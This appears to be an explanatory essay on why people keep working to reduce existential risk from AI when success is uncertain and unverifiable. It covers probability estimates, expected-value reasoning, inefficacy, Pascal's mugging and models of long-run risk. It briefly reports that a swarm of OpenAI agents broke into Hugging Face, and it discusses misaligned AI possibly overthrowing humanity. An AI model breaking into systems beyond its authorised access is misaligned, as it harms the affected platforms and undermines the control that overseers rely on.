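# Acting on existential risk when success can be neither guaranteed nor checked

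## The question: why continue when success is uncertain and cannot be checked?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The most discussed candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). As an example of loss without extinction, humanity would survive if a few million people lived on under a power they could never remove, but it would lose most of what it might have done or become.

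Some people spend their careers trying to prevent an existential catastrophe by lobbying for treaties, drafting safety rules, or studying how AI systems come to behave as they do. Most of them cannot say whether the effort will succeed, and many cannot say whether it helps at all. Moral philosophers and decision theorists have studied why they should carry on, and psychologists have studied what makes them do so. People in the field have written about both questions from experience, lately most often about AI.

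Nate Soares left Google in 2014 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended, and is now its president. Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that he has stopped saving for retirement because he thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. He also says that the disaster is not inevitable and that he does everything he can to stop it. These views are consistent, since "more than 50%" is far from certainty. But we can still ask why he continues, and whether he would have the same reason if the figure were 99%, or if he had no idea whether his efforts made things better.

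### Risk, an unknown number, and deep uncertainty

A person who bets on a fair die faces ordinary risk. They don't know how it will land, but they know the six outcomes, the one-in-six chance of each, and the stake. Betting on whether a tossed drawing pin will land point up is slightly worse, because nobody can tell the probability from the pin's shape. But that probability is a single number, and repeated tosses can estimate it. The typical error is at most five percentage points after 100 tosses and half a point after 10,000.

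Under deep uncertainty, people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. With AI, they disagree about all three. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Soares and the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard it is to align an AI (to make its goals match what people want), whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. These are questions about the model, and repeated trials, such as coin tosses, cannot answer them because we have no record of past civilizations that built such systems.

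A die also differs from the future because its outcome does not depend on what the players decide. In a 2026 CNN interview, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, objected that a fixed percentage makes the danger sound like "a roll of the dice", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI Could Threaten Humanity*. He said the chance is very low on the right path and higher than the usual figures on the wrong one. An outsider can still reach a single figure by putting a probability on each path and averaging, but this is harder for Amodei, who has to forecast a choice he is still helping to make. A belief about how a die will land cannot affect the roll, but Amodei (2026) had already called the belief in inevitable doom "self-fulfilling", as well as false, in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*.

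### How far apart the estimates lie

People in the field nevertheless give numerical best guesses at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, often called p(doom). The meaning of a figure depends on which event it refers to. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some speakers mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society.

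On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly agreed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports his view that AI could kill all humans and quotes his estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." That is a probability of more than 10% for one outcome only, human extinction caused by AI by about 2036. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that the estimate is Hubinger's own, not Anthropic's, and that he considers the risk from current models low. His colleague Samuel Marks spoke more broadly of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" and gave no number.

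Amodei's figures are for a vaguer outcome. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) at a conference in September 2025, he said he hated the term and put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% and "really, really well" at 75%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Two years earlier he had told Fortune (2023) that there was a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that "this will go wrong". The range of 10 to 25% that NDTV and others now attribute to him probably combines the two remarks. He did not mention extinction or give a date in either of them. Amodei and Hubinger may therefore not disagree, because a person can consistently put the chance of things going very badly at 25% and the chance of everyone dying within ten years at a bit under half of that.

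Yudkowsky is near the other end. DT Next's *DoomsdAI* opens with him telling a reporter, at their first meeting, that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill the reporter. Taken literally, that estimate covers one man's death at any point in his natural lifespan, though Yudkowsky plainly expects the rest of humanity to die the same way. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, gives the institute's more careful, conditional view that extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people at everything) with anything like present methods. It adds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe.

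Because the claim is conditional, the probability of extinction by this route is the probability that someone builds such a system multiplied by the probability of extinction if someone does. With invented figures of 60% for the first and 95% for the second, the product is 57%. A person can thus be almost sure of the conditional claim and still think that humanity's chances are not far from even, which seems to be roughly Soares's position. He compares his confidence to that of a chess player who, facing the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, is sure of losing but less sure which piece will give mate.

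Different definitions explain only part of the spread. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the probability of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, calls any figure a wild guess and the event much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. One person's estimates can also vary. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the field's founders, said in April 2024 that he thought the existential threat was above 50%. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate for the death of all humans within a decade, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mixture in experts' forecasts of AI progress, with about half of the total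 variation coming from disagreement between people and about half from each person's own uncertainty.

A forecasting tournament in 2022 avoided the problem of differing definitions by using one set for all 169 participants. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. The organizers' summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, gives estimates of the total risk from all causes by 2100. The median expert put catastrophe at 20% and extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The two groups did not converge, despite shared definitions, months of discussion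 and prizes for accuracy.

So far, past accuracy gives an outsider little reason to believe one group over the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored both groups on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate. Even if one group had clearly done better, that would have shown skill only at predicting events three years ahead.

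Critics conclude that probability estimates of AI existential risk are worthless. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that stating a probability implies expertise that nobody can have, because no one has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. The newsletter Big Technology calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and the percentages guesswork that looks like mathematics. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call this "pseudo-quantification" and point out that governments have to set priorities and do not worry much about alien invasions.

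This argument against the precision and authority of such estimates is hard to resist, and Hinton concedes most of it. But it does not show that the danger is small. Big Technology itself calls it unwise to dismiss the fears altogether, and Narayanan and Kapoor grant that it may be too late by the time the evidence is concrete. The disagreement may also be narrower than it looks. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), "10%" can be shorthand inside an AI company for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. On that reading, Hubinger's figure describes his state of mind more than it measures the risk itself. People still have to decide whether to spend a career on the problem, and calling the risk unquantifiable does not settle that decision.

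### Three ways in which success escapes checking

Even if the danger is real, someone working to reduce it may be unable to predict whether they will succeed. Coxon contacted Soares a day or two before he resigned, and Soares advised him to consider organizing his coworkers instead of quitting. Coxon quit anyway, and his post drew more than 110 million views. Soares, who has spent over a decade on the problem, now says he is "super glad" that Coxon ignored him. By his own account, he misjudged which of two steps would do more good, with only days to look ahead. He is glad about the attention the post drew, but predicting whether that attention will lower the risk requires looking much further ahead.

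Success is also hard to credit to one person's work. Coxon's post came a few weeks after a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, which had already alarmed people. Axios reported that the post became far more explosive when Hubinger backed it. If a treaty eventually follows, dividing the credit among Coxon, Hubinger, the people who had been lobbying for years, and the agents' break-in would require knowing what would have happened without each of them. A campaigner among thousands has the same difficulty if her campaign succeeds, because she cannot identify any part of the success that would have been missing without her.

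Finally, success may leave nothing to observe, because a disaster that does not happen might not have happened even without the effort to prevent it. Suppose an observer believes that the danger was 10% without a particular safety programme and 5% if the programme worked, and gives even odds that it worked. If the danger passes and humanity survives, the observer's confidence in the programme should rise from 50% to only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%, because survival was 95% likely if the programme worked and 90% likely if it did nothing. If the original danger had been 90%, survival would be much stronger evidence, and the same calculation would give about 90%. But to use that result, the observer must already know that the danger was 90%, and the size of the danger is what people dispute.

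Failure would provide no usable lessons either. Extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. A permanent collapse might leave survivors who knew that the precautions had failed, but they would have no second chance to use that knowledge.

### The missing climber: two kinds of reason

The search for a climber missing on a winter route can have the same structure on a smaller scale. After three nights far below freezing, the leader of the rescue team thinks the climber is probably dead, but the team goes out again on the fourth morning without knowing whether there is anyone left to save. If one of twenty searchers finds her, the other nineteen helped by ruling out the empty gullies, though none of them can say how much. If snow closes the mountain and her body is never found, the team will not learn whether she was alive that morning. The rescuers do have one advantage over Soares, in that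 they can consult the records of earlier searches.

A volunteer's motivation for going out that morning is whatever in fact moved him. Perhaps his friends were going, or he could not bear to sit at home. His justification is what made it reasonable or right to go. A man who goes only to look brave may still be joining a search that was well worth making, and another may see excellent reasons to go but stay in bed.

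The volunteer might justify the search by saying that the missing woman may be alive and that the team may be able to bring her down. This is an outcome-based reason, one that comes from the results the act is expected to have. Those results also include the chance of returning a body to her family and the risk that a searcher dies. He might instead say that someone is missing and the team is able to look, so they have to try. This is a duty-based reason, which comes from a requirement on the agent and not only from the expected results. The team can meet that requirement without finding her, but only by doing what might find her.

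The two reasons respond differently when the facts change. If the leader's estimate of the chance that the missing person is alive falls from one in five to one in a thousand, the part of the outcome-based reason that rests on saving her becomes 200 times weaker, while the danger to the searchers stays the same. The duty-based reason need not weaken by the same proportion, though few people would think it just as strong after a month.

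In practice people give both kinds of reason, sometimes together. Soares says that he does not think the disaster is inevitable, which leaves room for an outcome-based reason, that his work might make a difference. He then recalls C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay on living with the atomic bomb, in which the bomb, if it comes, finds people playing tennis. Soares gives his own version: "Let it find us lobbying our governments for nuclear nonproliferation treaties." Here the bomb falls despite the lobbying, so the reason to lobby does not depend on success.

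## Expected results as a reason to continue

The thought that one's work might make a difference has an exact form in decision theory. Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. To find out what an effort is worth, a person calculates the expected value of the future with the effort and without it, and subtracts. Suppose that survival is worth V more than catastrophe, and that the effort raises the probability of survival from p₀ to p₁. The effort is then worth

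(p₁ − p₀) × V

minus its cost, which includes whatever good the person would have done otherwise.

An effort can be worthwhile even when success is unlikely, because only the change in probability counts. A rescue team that raises a climber's chance of survival from 3% to 4% does as much good, on average, as one that raises it from 80% to 81%, even though the climber in the first case will nearly always die. Someone who joins a cause that was going to succeed anyway does not make its success any more likely.

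### Eight million expected lives

In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal and immediately announced that he was leaving for AI safety. He first planned to work at OpenAI. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reports that he considers AI safety the most important question of our time and thought an AI laboratory was the best place to work on it. By September he had instead founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute with Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, according to the introduction to Jackson's interview *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* ("I am afraid for our safety"). The institute will bring up to 30 mathematicians at a time to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) puts its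 initial funding at US$10 million.

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, joined the institute's advisory panel without sharing Tsimerman's degree of alarm. He says he doesn't know how worried he ought to be. But in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) argues that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, "surely that's worth doing", because the expected number of lives saved is over eight million (0.001 × a world population of about 8.3 billion).

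Eight million is the expected number of lives saved. There is one chance in a thousand that the mathematicians save everybody, and 999 that their work changes nothing. The 0.1% is an assumption about what mathematicians might achieve as a group, and it has to mean 0.1 percentage points. If the danger is 10% and they remove a thousandth of it, the risk drops by only 0.01 points and the expected number of lives saved falls to 830,000.

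The table divides the total among different numbers of contributors and varies the supposed change. It counts only people now alive.

| Rise in the probability of survival | Expected lives in total | Average for each of 100 contributors | Average for each of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 83 million | 830,000 | 8,300 |
| 0.1 point (Gowers's figure) | 8.3 million | 83,000 | 830 |
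| 0.001 point | 83,000 | 830 | 8.3 |
| 0.000001 point | 83 | 0.83 | 0.0083 |

The arithmetic is simple, but nobody has measured the number in the left-hand column, and we would learn little about it from humanity's survival. The estimates of a mathematician who accepts the second row and a critic who accepts the fourth differ by a factor of 100,000, and no experiment now available could settle their disagreement.

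We can still work out how large the change must be before the effort beats an ordinary good cause. Harris, in *Summary*, a digest of a paper by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, supposes that £1,500 spent on mosquito nets will probably save a life. At roughly $2,000 a life, the institute's $10 million would save about 5,000 people. To match that, the institute would have to raise the probability of survival by about 0.00006 percentage points, or one in 1.7 million. Gowers's figure could therefore be more than 1,600 times too high and the money would still be well spent. Even with that wide margin, the figure is still a guess, and the true change might be zero, or even negative if the effort backfires.

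The value of survival is just as uncertain. If human life continued for another billion years at 10 billion lives a century, survival would be worth 10¹⁷ lives, and even the bottom row of the table would come to a billion lives. Anyone who counts future people in this way can justify the work with a tiny change in probability, so critics suspect that the method could justify anything.

Gowers uses "surely" when comparing the work with doing nothing, but the formula requires a comparison with the best alternative. Tsimerman himself accepts that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more than better theory, especially in the short term. He answers that the situation needs "all hands on deck". The less mathematicians would add to a treaty campaign, the stronger this answer is.

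He also had a personal reason to leave, since he saw little future for the kind of mathematical research he enjoyed. In the formula, this means he gives up less by moving, but the benefit of the move may also be smaller. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa* relays a New York Times report in which a visiting statistician at another Berkeley safety group said that AI systems now solve in hours problems he had expected to spend years on. If the systems can soon do the mathematics of AI safety as well, a human mathematician can contribute only what he adds before then or what the systems would leave undone.

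### Whether one person changes anything

The averages in the table don't measure the difference each contributor makes. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, gives the case of five people who together save 25 lives when four people would have been enough. The average is five lives each, but any one of the five could have left to save somebody else and all 25 would still have lived.

The problem of inefficacy is that one person's contribution seems to make no difference to the result. This is awkward for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, because a thousand people may do great good together even though the result would have been the same if any one of them had not taken part.

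Kagan's solution uses the example of a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases have no effect on how many birds the farm raises, but every 25th sale triggers an order for another 25. A shopper who doesn't know how many have sold since the last order has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is that one more suffers. This is the same for any crate size, because if the butcher reorders after every T sales, the shopper has a 1 in T chance of affecting T birds.

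Kagan then corrects his own description. If exactly 25 people buy that day, every purchase, including the first, was necessary for the order. If 67 people buy, none of the purchases was necessary, because 66 would have led to the same two crates. A purchase therefore makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, and without special information the chance of that is still 1 in 25. The argument fails with special information, because a shopper who knows for certain that 66 other people will buy can be sure that his own purchase does no harm.

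The same reasoning can support campaigning. Suppose a government will sign an AI treaty once a campaign reaches some number of supporters between 50,001 and 150,000, every number in that range is equally likely, and 100,000 people have already joined. The next person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of tipping the balance. If the treaty would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 83 million lives in expectation, and joining would save 830.

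But the chance that one act makes the difference can be far smaller than the average suggests. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, describes a man called Richard who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. The expected effect of one purchase is close to zero because sales almost never come near the threshold. Kagan's method, however, seems to give each buyer a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 extra shirts, or one shirt on average. If monthly sales were normally distributed with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500, one purchase would add less than a ten-millionth of a shirt on average. A campaigner would be in the same position if 100,000 people were marching and the government would not act unless at least ten million did.

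Nefsky (2018), in *Consumer Choice and Collective Impact*, objects to another of Kagan's assumptions, that a company's response matches the threshold that triggers it, so that a shortfall of 1,000 sales leads to 1,000 fewer chickens. The company could instead advertise, look for buyers abroad and cut production only a little. Similarly, a campaign large enough to alarm a government minister may produce only a voluntary code of conduct when its supporters wanted a treaty.

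Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, concede that Kagan's rule is not generally true but argue that real shoppers are seldom in the position of Richard's customers. Market data suggest that a million extra purchases lead to about 760,000 extra chickens, an average of 0.76 each. Production might respond to sales in large, irregular jumps, but a shopper doesn't know where the jumps are or what the year's total will be. Averaging over the possibilities smooths out the jumps. If the shopper's uncertainty about national consumption follows a bell curve centred on 9.6 billion chickens with a standard deviation of 10 million, the expected effect of one purchase is at least 0.68 of a chicken. The argument fails when someone knows the total much more precisely than the scale on which production responds, as Richard's customers do.

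They also address the idea that a long supply chain absorbs one person's influence. If shops sent their orders by carrier pigeon and only one pigeon in ten arrived, a single purchase would have a tenth of its normal effect, but so would each of a million purchases. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) makes the same point about buffers in general, arguing that the strongest reasons for thinking one person's effort is pointless apply equally to the group's effort.

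This is mostly good news for the campaigner, who rarely knows how much support a treaty needs and can treat her share as roughly the average. It helps researchers less. Thirty mathematicians looking for the same theorem are like Kagan's five rescuers, since the thirtieth may only find in March what somebody else would have found in May, and the two months matter only if they fall before the danger arrives. The analogy is also incomplete for both groups, because Isaacs and his co-authors could start from an observed effect of 0.76 chickens per purchase, whereas no one has observed how a thousand extra researchers or campaigners change the risk of extinction. Their argument connects one person's effect to the group's effect, which Gowers had to suppose.

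### Tiny chances of enormous prizes

If that number is extremely small, the case for working on existential risk may resemble Pascal's mugging, a problem named after Pascal's wager on the existence of God. A stranger says, without evidence, that something terrible will happen unless you give him five dollars. Even if you think he is almost certainly lying, and put the chance that he can kill 10³⁰ people at one in 10²⁰, the expected loss from refusing is ten billion lives. If you lower your estimate, he can threaten more people. Unless your estimate falls as fast as his threats grow, strictly maximizing expected value requires you to pay him.

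Pascal's mugging combines a small probability with a prize or threat large enough to outweigh every ordinary consideration. The small probability alone cannot be the problem. Speyer, in *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, puts the chance of a serious crash on a short car journey at around one in a hundred million, and wearing a seatbelt is still sensible.

In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that, for any sure good, a chance of something better, however small, is preferable if the better thing is good enough. In Harris's example, the alternative to the mosquito nets is research on computer simulations of brains, which might let valuable life continue indefinitely but is probably physically impossible. Most people would buy the nets, but Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, thinks the research may be the better choice.

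His argument can start from a modest trade, without first accepting expected value. A 99.9% chance of saving a million lives seems clearly better than saving one life for certain. Each further trade cuts the remaining chance by 0.1% and multiplies the number of people saved by a million. That gives up little probability for an immense gain, so each trade looks as good as the last. After about 23,000 trades, the chance of saving anyone is one in ten billion. If every trade is an improvement, and a series of improvements is itself an improvement, then this final long shot is better than saving one life for certain.

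Someone who rejects the conclusion has to refuse at least one of the trades, and Wilkinson argues that every way of doing so has serious drawbacks. One way is to say that extra lives add less and less value the more lives there already are, so that total value has an upper limit. But then the value of saving a billion people depends on how many good lives there have already been, and a donor choosing between two charities might have to find out how well people lived in ancient Egypt, even though neither charity can affect those lives.

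The philosopher Bradley Monton defends the simpler approach of ignoring very small probabilities, largely because it avoids fanaticism. D'Alembert and Buffon proposed the same idea in the 18th century. Someone who follows it keeps the five dollars without disputing the mugger's numbers. It also fits how people live, since almost nobody plans the day around a one-in-a-trillion accident.

Such a rule needs a threshold, however, and two projects with the same enormous prize may fall just on either side of it. Harris notes that the rule would then treat them differently because of a difference in probability too small for anyone to estimate. The rule's results also depend on what counts as one risk. A driver who ignored every chance below one in ten million would never fasten a seatbelt, because the chance of a serious crash on each journey is one in 100 million. Over a lifetime of 50,000 journeys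 the chance is about 1 in 2,000, so the rule gives sensible advice only if the driver applies it to all the journeys together.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that every theory of such choices has at least one of three serious drawbacks. A reckless theory recommends giving up a sure good, however large, for a tiny chance of a huge one. A timid theory permits someone to turn down an increase of any size in the prize to avoid a tiny increase in the risk of getting nothing. In Wilkinson's sequence, a timid person might keep a 50% chance of saving a million people when offered a 49.95% chance of saving as many as you like. The third kind of theory denies that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone who accepts such a theory can approve all 23,000 trades and still prefer the certain life at the start, but will have trouble explaining how to choose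 when all the options are available at once.

Wilkinson's willingness to be reckless looks better after this, but it leads to its own paradox. In the St. Petersburg game, a coin is flipped until it lands heads, and the player saves two lives if that happens on the first flip, four on the second, eight on the third, and so on. Each of the infinitely many possible outcomes adds one life to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, but every actual result is finite. A strict follower of expected value would therefore give up whatever she had just won for another game, even a slightly worse one. She knows this before the first flip, so she might as well swap the original game for the worse one at the start.

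Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes this as a reason to reject the most comprehensive form of fanaticism, and the failure of transitivity as a reason to reject the most comprehensive opposition to it. He thinks rationality permits a range of attitudes between the two. This seems the most defensible position at present. A person may then follow expected value even when the probabilities are quite small without being irrational, but has no grounds for telling someone who stops at larger probabilities that she has made a mistake.

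### A large danger and a small share

People who work on AI risk usually answer that this doesn't apply to them, because they think the danger is large. Speyer says that no major advocate of AI safety has argued that the size of the catastrophe makes its probability irrelevant. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Sceptics give much lower figures, and Antena 3 reports that professional forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1%. But even a 0.5% chance is 500,000 times the chance of a serious crash on Speyer's car journey.

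So it is wrong to accuse them of worrying about a negligible danger. But the formula multiplies the value of survival by how much an action reduces the danger, not by how large the danger is. If an asteroid were certain to hit the Earth tomorrow and nobody could deflect it, the danger would be as large as possible, but trying to deflect it would have an expected value of zero. A large danger leaves room for a large reduction, but people may not be able to achieve it, and one person's share of any reduction would be smaller still.

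Yudkowsky rejects multiplying tiny probabilities by large impacts in reasoning about existential risk. He says that if one project has only a minute chance of affecting the fate of the world, there should be another with a better chance. But he adds that in any large effort that either succeeds or fails, each extra dollar or hour raises the probability of success only slightly. In his view, contributing to such an effort would be a Pascalian wager only if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny probability.

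The reply works on Gowers's supposition. If 100 mathematicians share a change of 0.1 percentage points equally, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the difference, which is a thousand times the chance of a serious crash on a short drive. With 10,000 contributors, each person's chance would still be ten times that of a crash. A career demands far more than fastening a seatbelt, but 8.3 billion lives are at stake rather than one.

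The reply may not solve the problem for everyone. Tarsney discusses a young person deciding whether to enter her country's diplomatic service to help prevent nuclear war. He grants that the risk of nuclear war over the next century may be quite substantial, but still treats her choice as an extreme trade-off, because her career would change the probability only slightly and she could almost certainly do significant good elsewhere. Someone reluctant to give up a sure benefit for a one-in-a-million chance of a vast one may still be reluctant after learning that the danger itself is 50%.

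Monton's rule doesn't settle her case either, because the answer depends on how she describes the possible outcomes. If she describes them as war and peace, her career might raise the chance of peace from 70% to 70.0001%. Both outcomes remain likely, so there is no small probability to ignore, and the tiny improvement counts in full. If she instead considers the outcome in which she personally prevents a war, its probability is one in a million, and she should ignore it if the rule's threshold is higher than that. The driver had the same difficulty with her journeys, and it is a reason to judge a small contribution as part of the larger effort it belongs to, as Yudkowsky does.

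The larger effort then needs grounds for thinking that its chance of success is more than negligible, even if they don't supply a figure. A campaigner can point to past treaties and to legislators who changed their minds, and a mathematician can at least describe the theorem he is looking for and how an engineer would use it. Someone who has no such grounds, and defends a number above zero only by pointing to how much is at stake, is using the reasoning that the mugger relies on. Speyer adds that the charge also applies if humanity's chance of survival is itself minute, because a wonderful future then has the same role in the argument as the mugger's threat.

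## When the odds of survival look very low

At least two kinds of pessimism can weaken the reason to reduce existential risk, even though a higher risk would seem to strengthen it. Someone who expects a high risk in every century, not only this one, must also expect the future she is trying to save to be short. And someone who thinks humanity has almost no chance of surviving may find that even doubling that chance leaves it very low.

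### What a safer century is worth

The philosopher David Thorstad works out the first effect in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He starts from a simple model by another philosopher, Toby Ord, in which every century of human life has the same value v, every century carries the same risk of extinction r, and nothing has value after extinction. Humanity gets through this century with probability 1 − r, through the next one as well with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

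v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 1%, it is worth 99.

If an effort cuts this century's risk, r, by a fraction f and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged, the chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival secures this century, worth v, and the rest of the future, worth v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The effort is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv, which does not depend on the level of risk.

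Cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth the same whether the risk is high or low, because a higher risk leaves more danger to remove but a less valuable future to protect. If the risk is 20%, the cut lowers it by two percentage points and the future is worth five centuries, so the cut is worth a tenth of a century. If the risk is 1%, the cut lowers it by only 0.1 points, but the future is worth 100 centuries, so the cut is again worth a tenth of a century. Even eliminating this century's risk entirely would be worth just one century.

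Comparing risk reductions by equal numbers of percentage points makes a pessimist's position worse. She might argue that this comparison is fairer than comparing halvings, because halving a 20% risk is much harder than halving a 1% risk. But cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a whole century if the risk is 1%, and only a twentieth of a century if it is 20%.

Thorstad also considers the case where later centuries are better than this one. If a century's value grows with the square of its distance from now, the tenth century from now is worth 100 times as much as the present one, and the twentieth 400 times. Cutting this century's risk by 10% is then worth as much as 49,950 present centuries when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5 when it is 20%. Lowering the risk in all future centuries doesn't help much either. If all centuries are equally valuable and the risk is 20%,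 a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of a century.

None of this undermines Gowers's calculation, which includes only people now alive. On Thorstad's model, if a century contains 10 billion lives, cutting a 20% risk by 0.1 percentage points would be worth 50 million lives, several times Gowers's figure. But a pessimist doesn't expect humanity to last a billion years, so she can no longer multiply by that many years of future people.

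### If the danger later passes

The result changes if the risk is high now but will be low later, a possibility that Thorstad calls the time of perils, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose the danger lasts N centuries, with risk r in each, and then falls to s for good. Cutting this century's risk by the fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first term, the gain while the danger lasts, is never more than one century's value. The second can be far larger. It multiplies the added chance of surviving this century (fr) by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future after them. The table gives Thorstad's results, in centuries, for a 10% cut in a risk that starts at 20%.

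| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 | Danger lasts 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Reducing existential risk has large value only if the period of danger is short and the risk afterwards is close to zero. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who has the same chance on each day of a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving and should take great care. The second has a chance of about four in 10³⁶, so she might as well enjoy the time she has.

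Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Pessimists blame the present danger on powerful new technology, and later technology will presumably be more powerful. The counterargument he takes most seriously is an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which people gain less from extra consumption as their society grows richer, so it spends more on safety until the risk approaches zero. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the risks from AI and engineered pandemics come from technology. It also assumes that societies divide their resources optimally, when in practice each country would rather leave the world's safety to the others.

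He sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, which is the case that matters most for people who work on AI. A reply to him, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, distinguishes risks that persist, such as asteroids, from the risk of a transition that humanity goes through once. Superintelligent AI may be the second kind. If humanity survives its arrival, that danger may be over, and a well-behaved system might also suppress the other dangers. The author puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%.

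That is enough to change the answer. Suppose a person gives a 10% probability to the table's best case, in which two dangerous centuries are followed by a risk of 0.01%, and 90% to a constant risk of 20%. A 10% cut in risk is then worth about 16 centuries on average, 160 times its value under constant risk alone. A commenter asked why the probability should be 5% and not 0.5%. At 0.5% the average falls to 0.9 centuries, so the result still depends heavily on a number that the author calls a subjective judgement.

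If the danger is confined to a single transition, pessimism about it does not weaken the argument. Survival is then worth the same whether the chance of failure was 20% or 90%, and so is each percentage point of risk removed. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) compares halving a risk of 50% with halving a risk of 1%. If survival brings one fixed reward, the first is worth 50 times as much as the second. If the figures are instead yearly risks that continue until extinction, and the effort halves them permanently, the first adds two years to humanity's expected future and the second adds 100.

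How long the benefit lasts also matters. A law that restricts AI computing may last only until the next government repeals it, and a model that counts in centuries cannot represent that. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* rebuilds the model in years. In one example, the yearly risk is 0.2229% for a hundred years (about 20% in total) and 0.01% after that, in a universe that lasts 10,000 years. Halving the risk for the first five years adds about 29 years to humanity's expected future. If the yearly risk stayed at 0.2229%, the same halving would add 2.5 years.

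Thorstad's argument applies to someone who expects each century to be about as dangerous as this one. If someone instead fears one particular event, and has some reason to think life would be much safer afterwards, her pessimism about that event doesn't make preventing it less valuable.

### Whether fear of extinction makes people impatient

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that pessimism also makes people less patient, because they value a benefit less if they may not live to enjoy it. In their model, a person dies in any given period with probability m, and humanity dies out with probability M. A purely selfish person multiplies the value of a benefit one period away by (1 − M)(1 − m), treating the two risks alike.

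For people who care about their descendants, it matters whether they alone die or everyone does. If births replace deaths, so that a family neither grows nor shrinks, any benefit the founder dies too early to receive goes to someone else in the family. The individual risk m then drops out, and the factor is 1 − M. A terminally ill woman can still save for her children, but she has nobody to save for if everyone is going to die. The "selfish gene" version of the model lies in between, because a child carries only about half of a parent's genes and so only partly replaces the parent.

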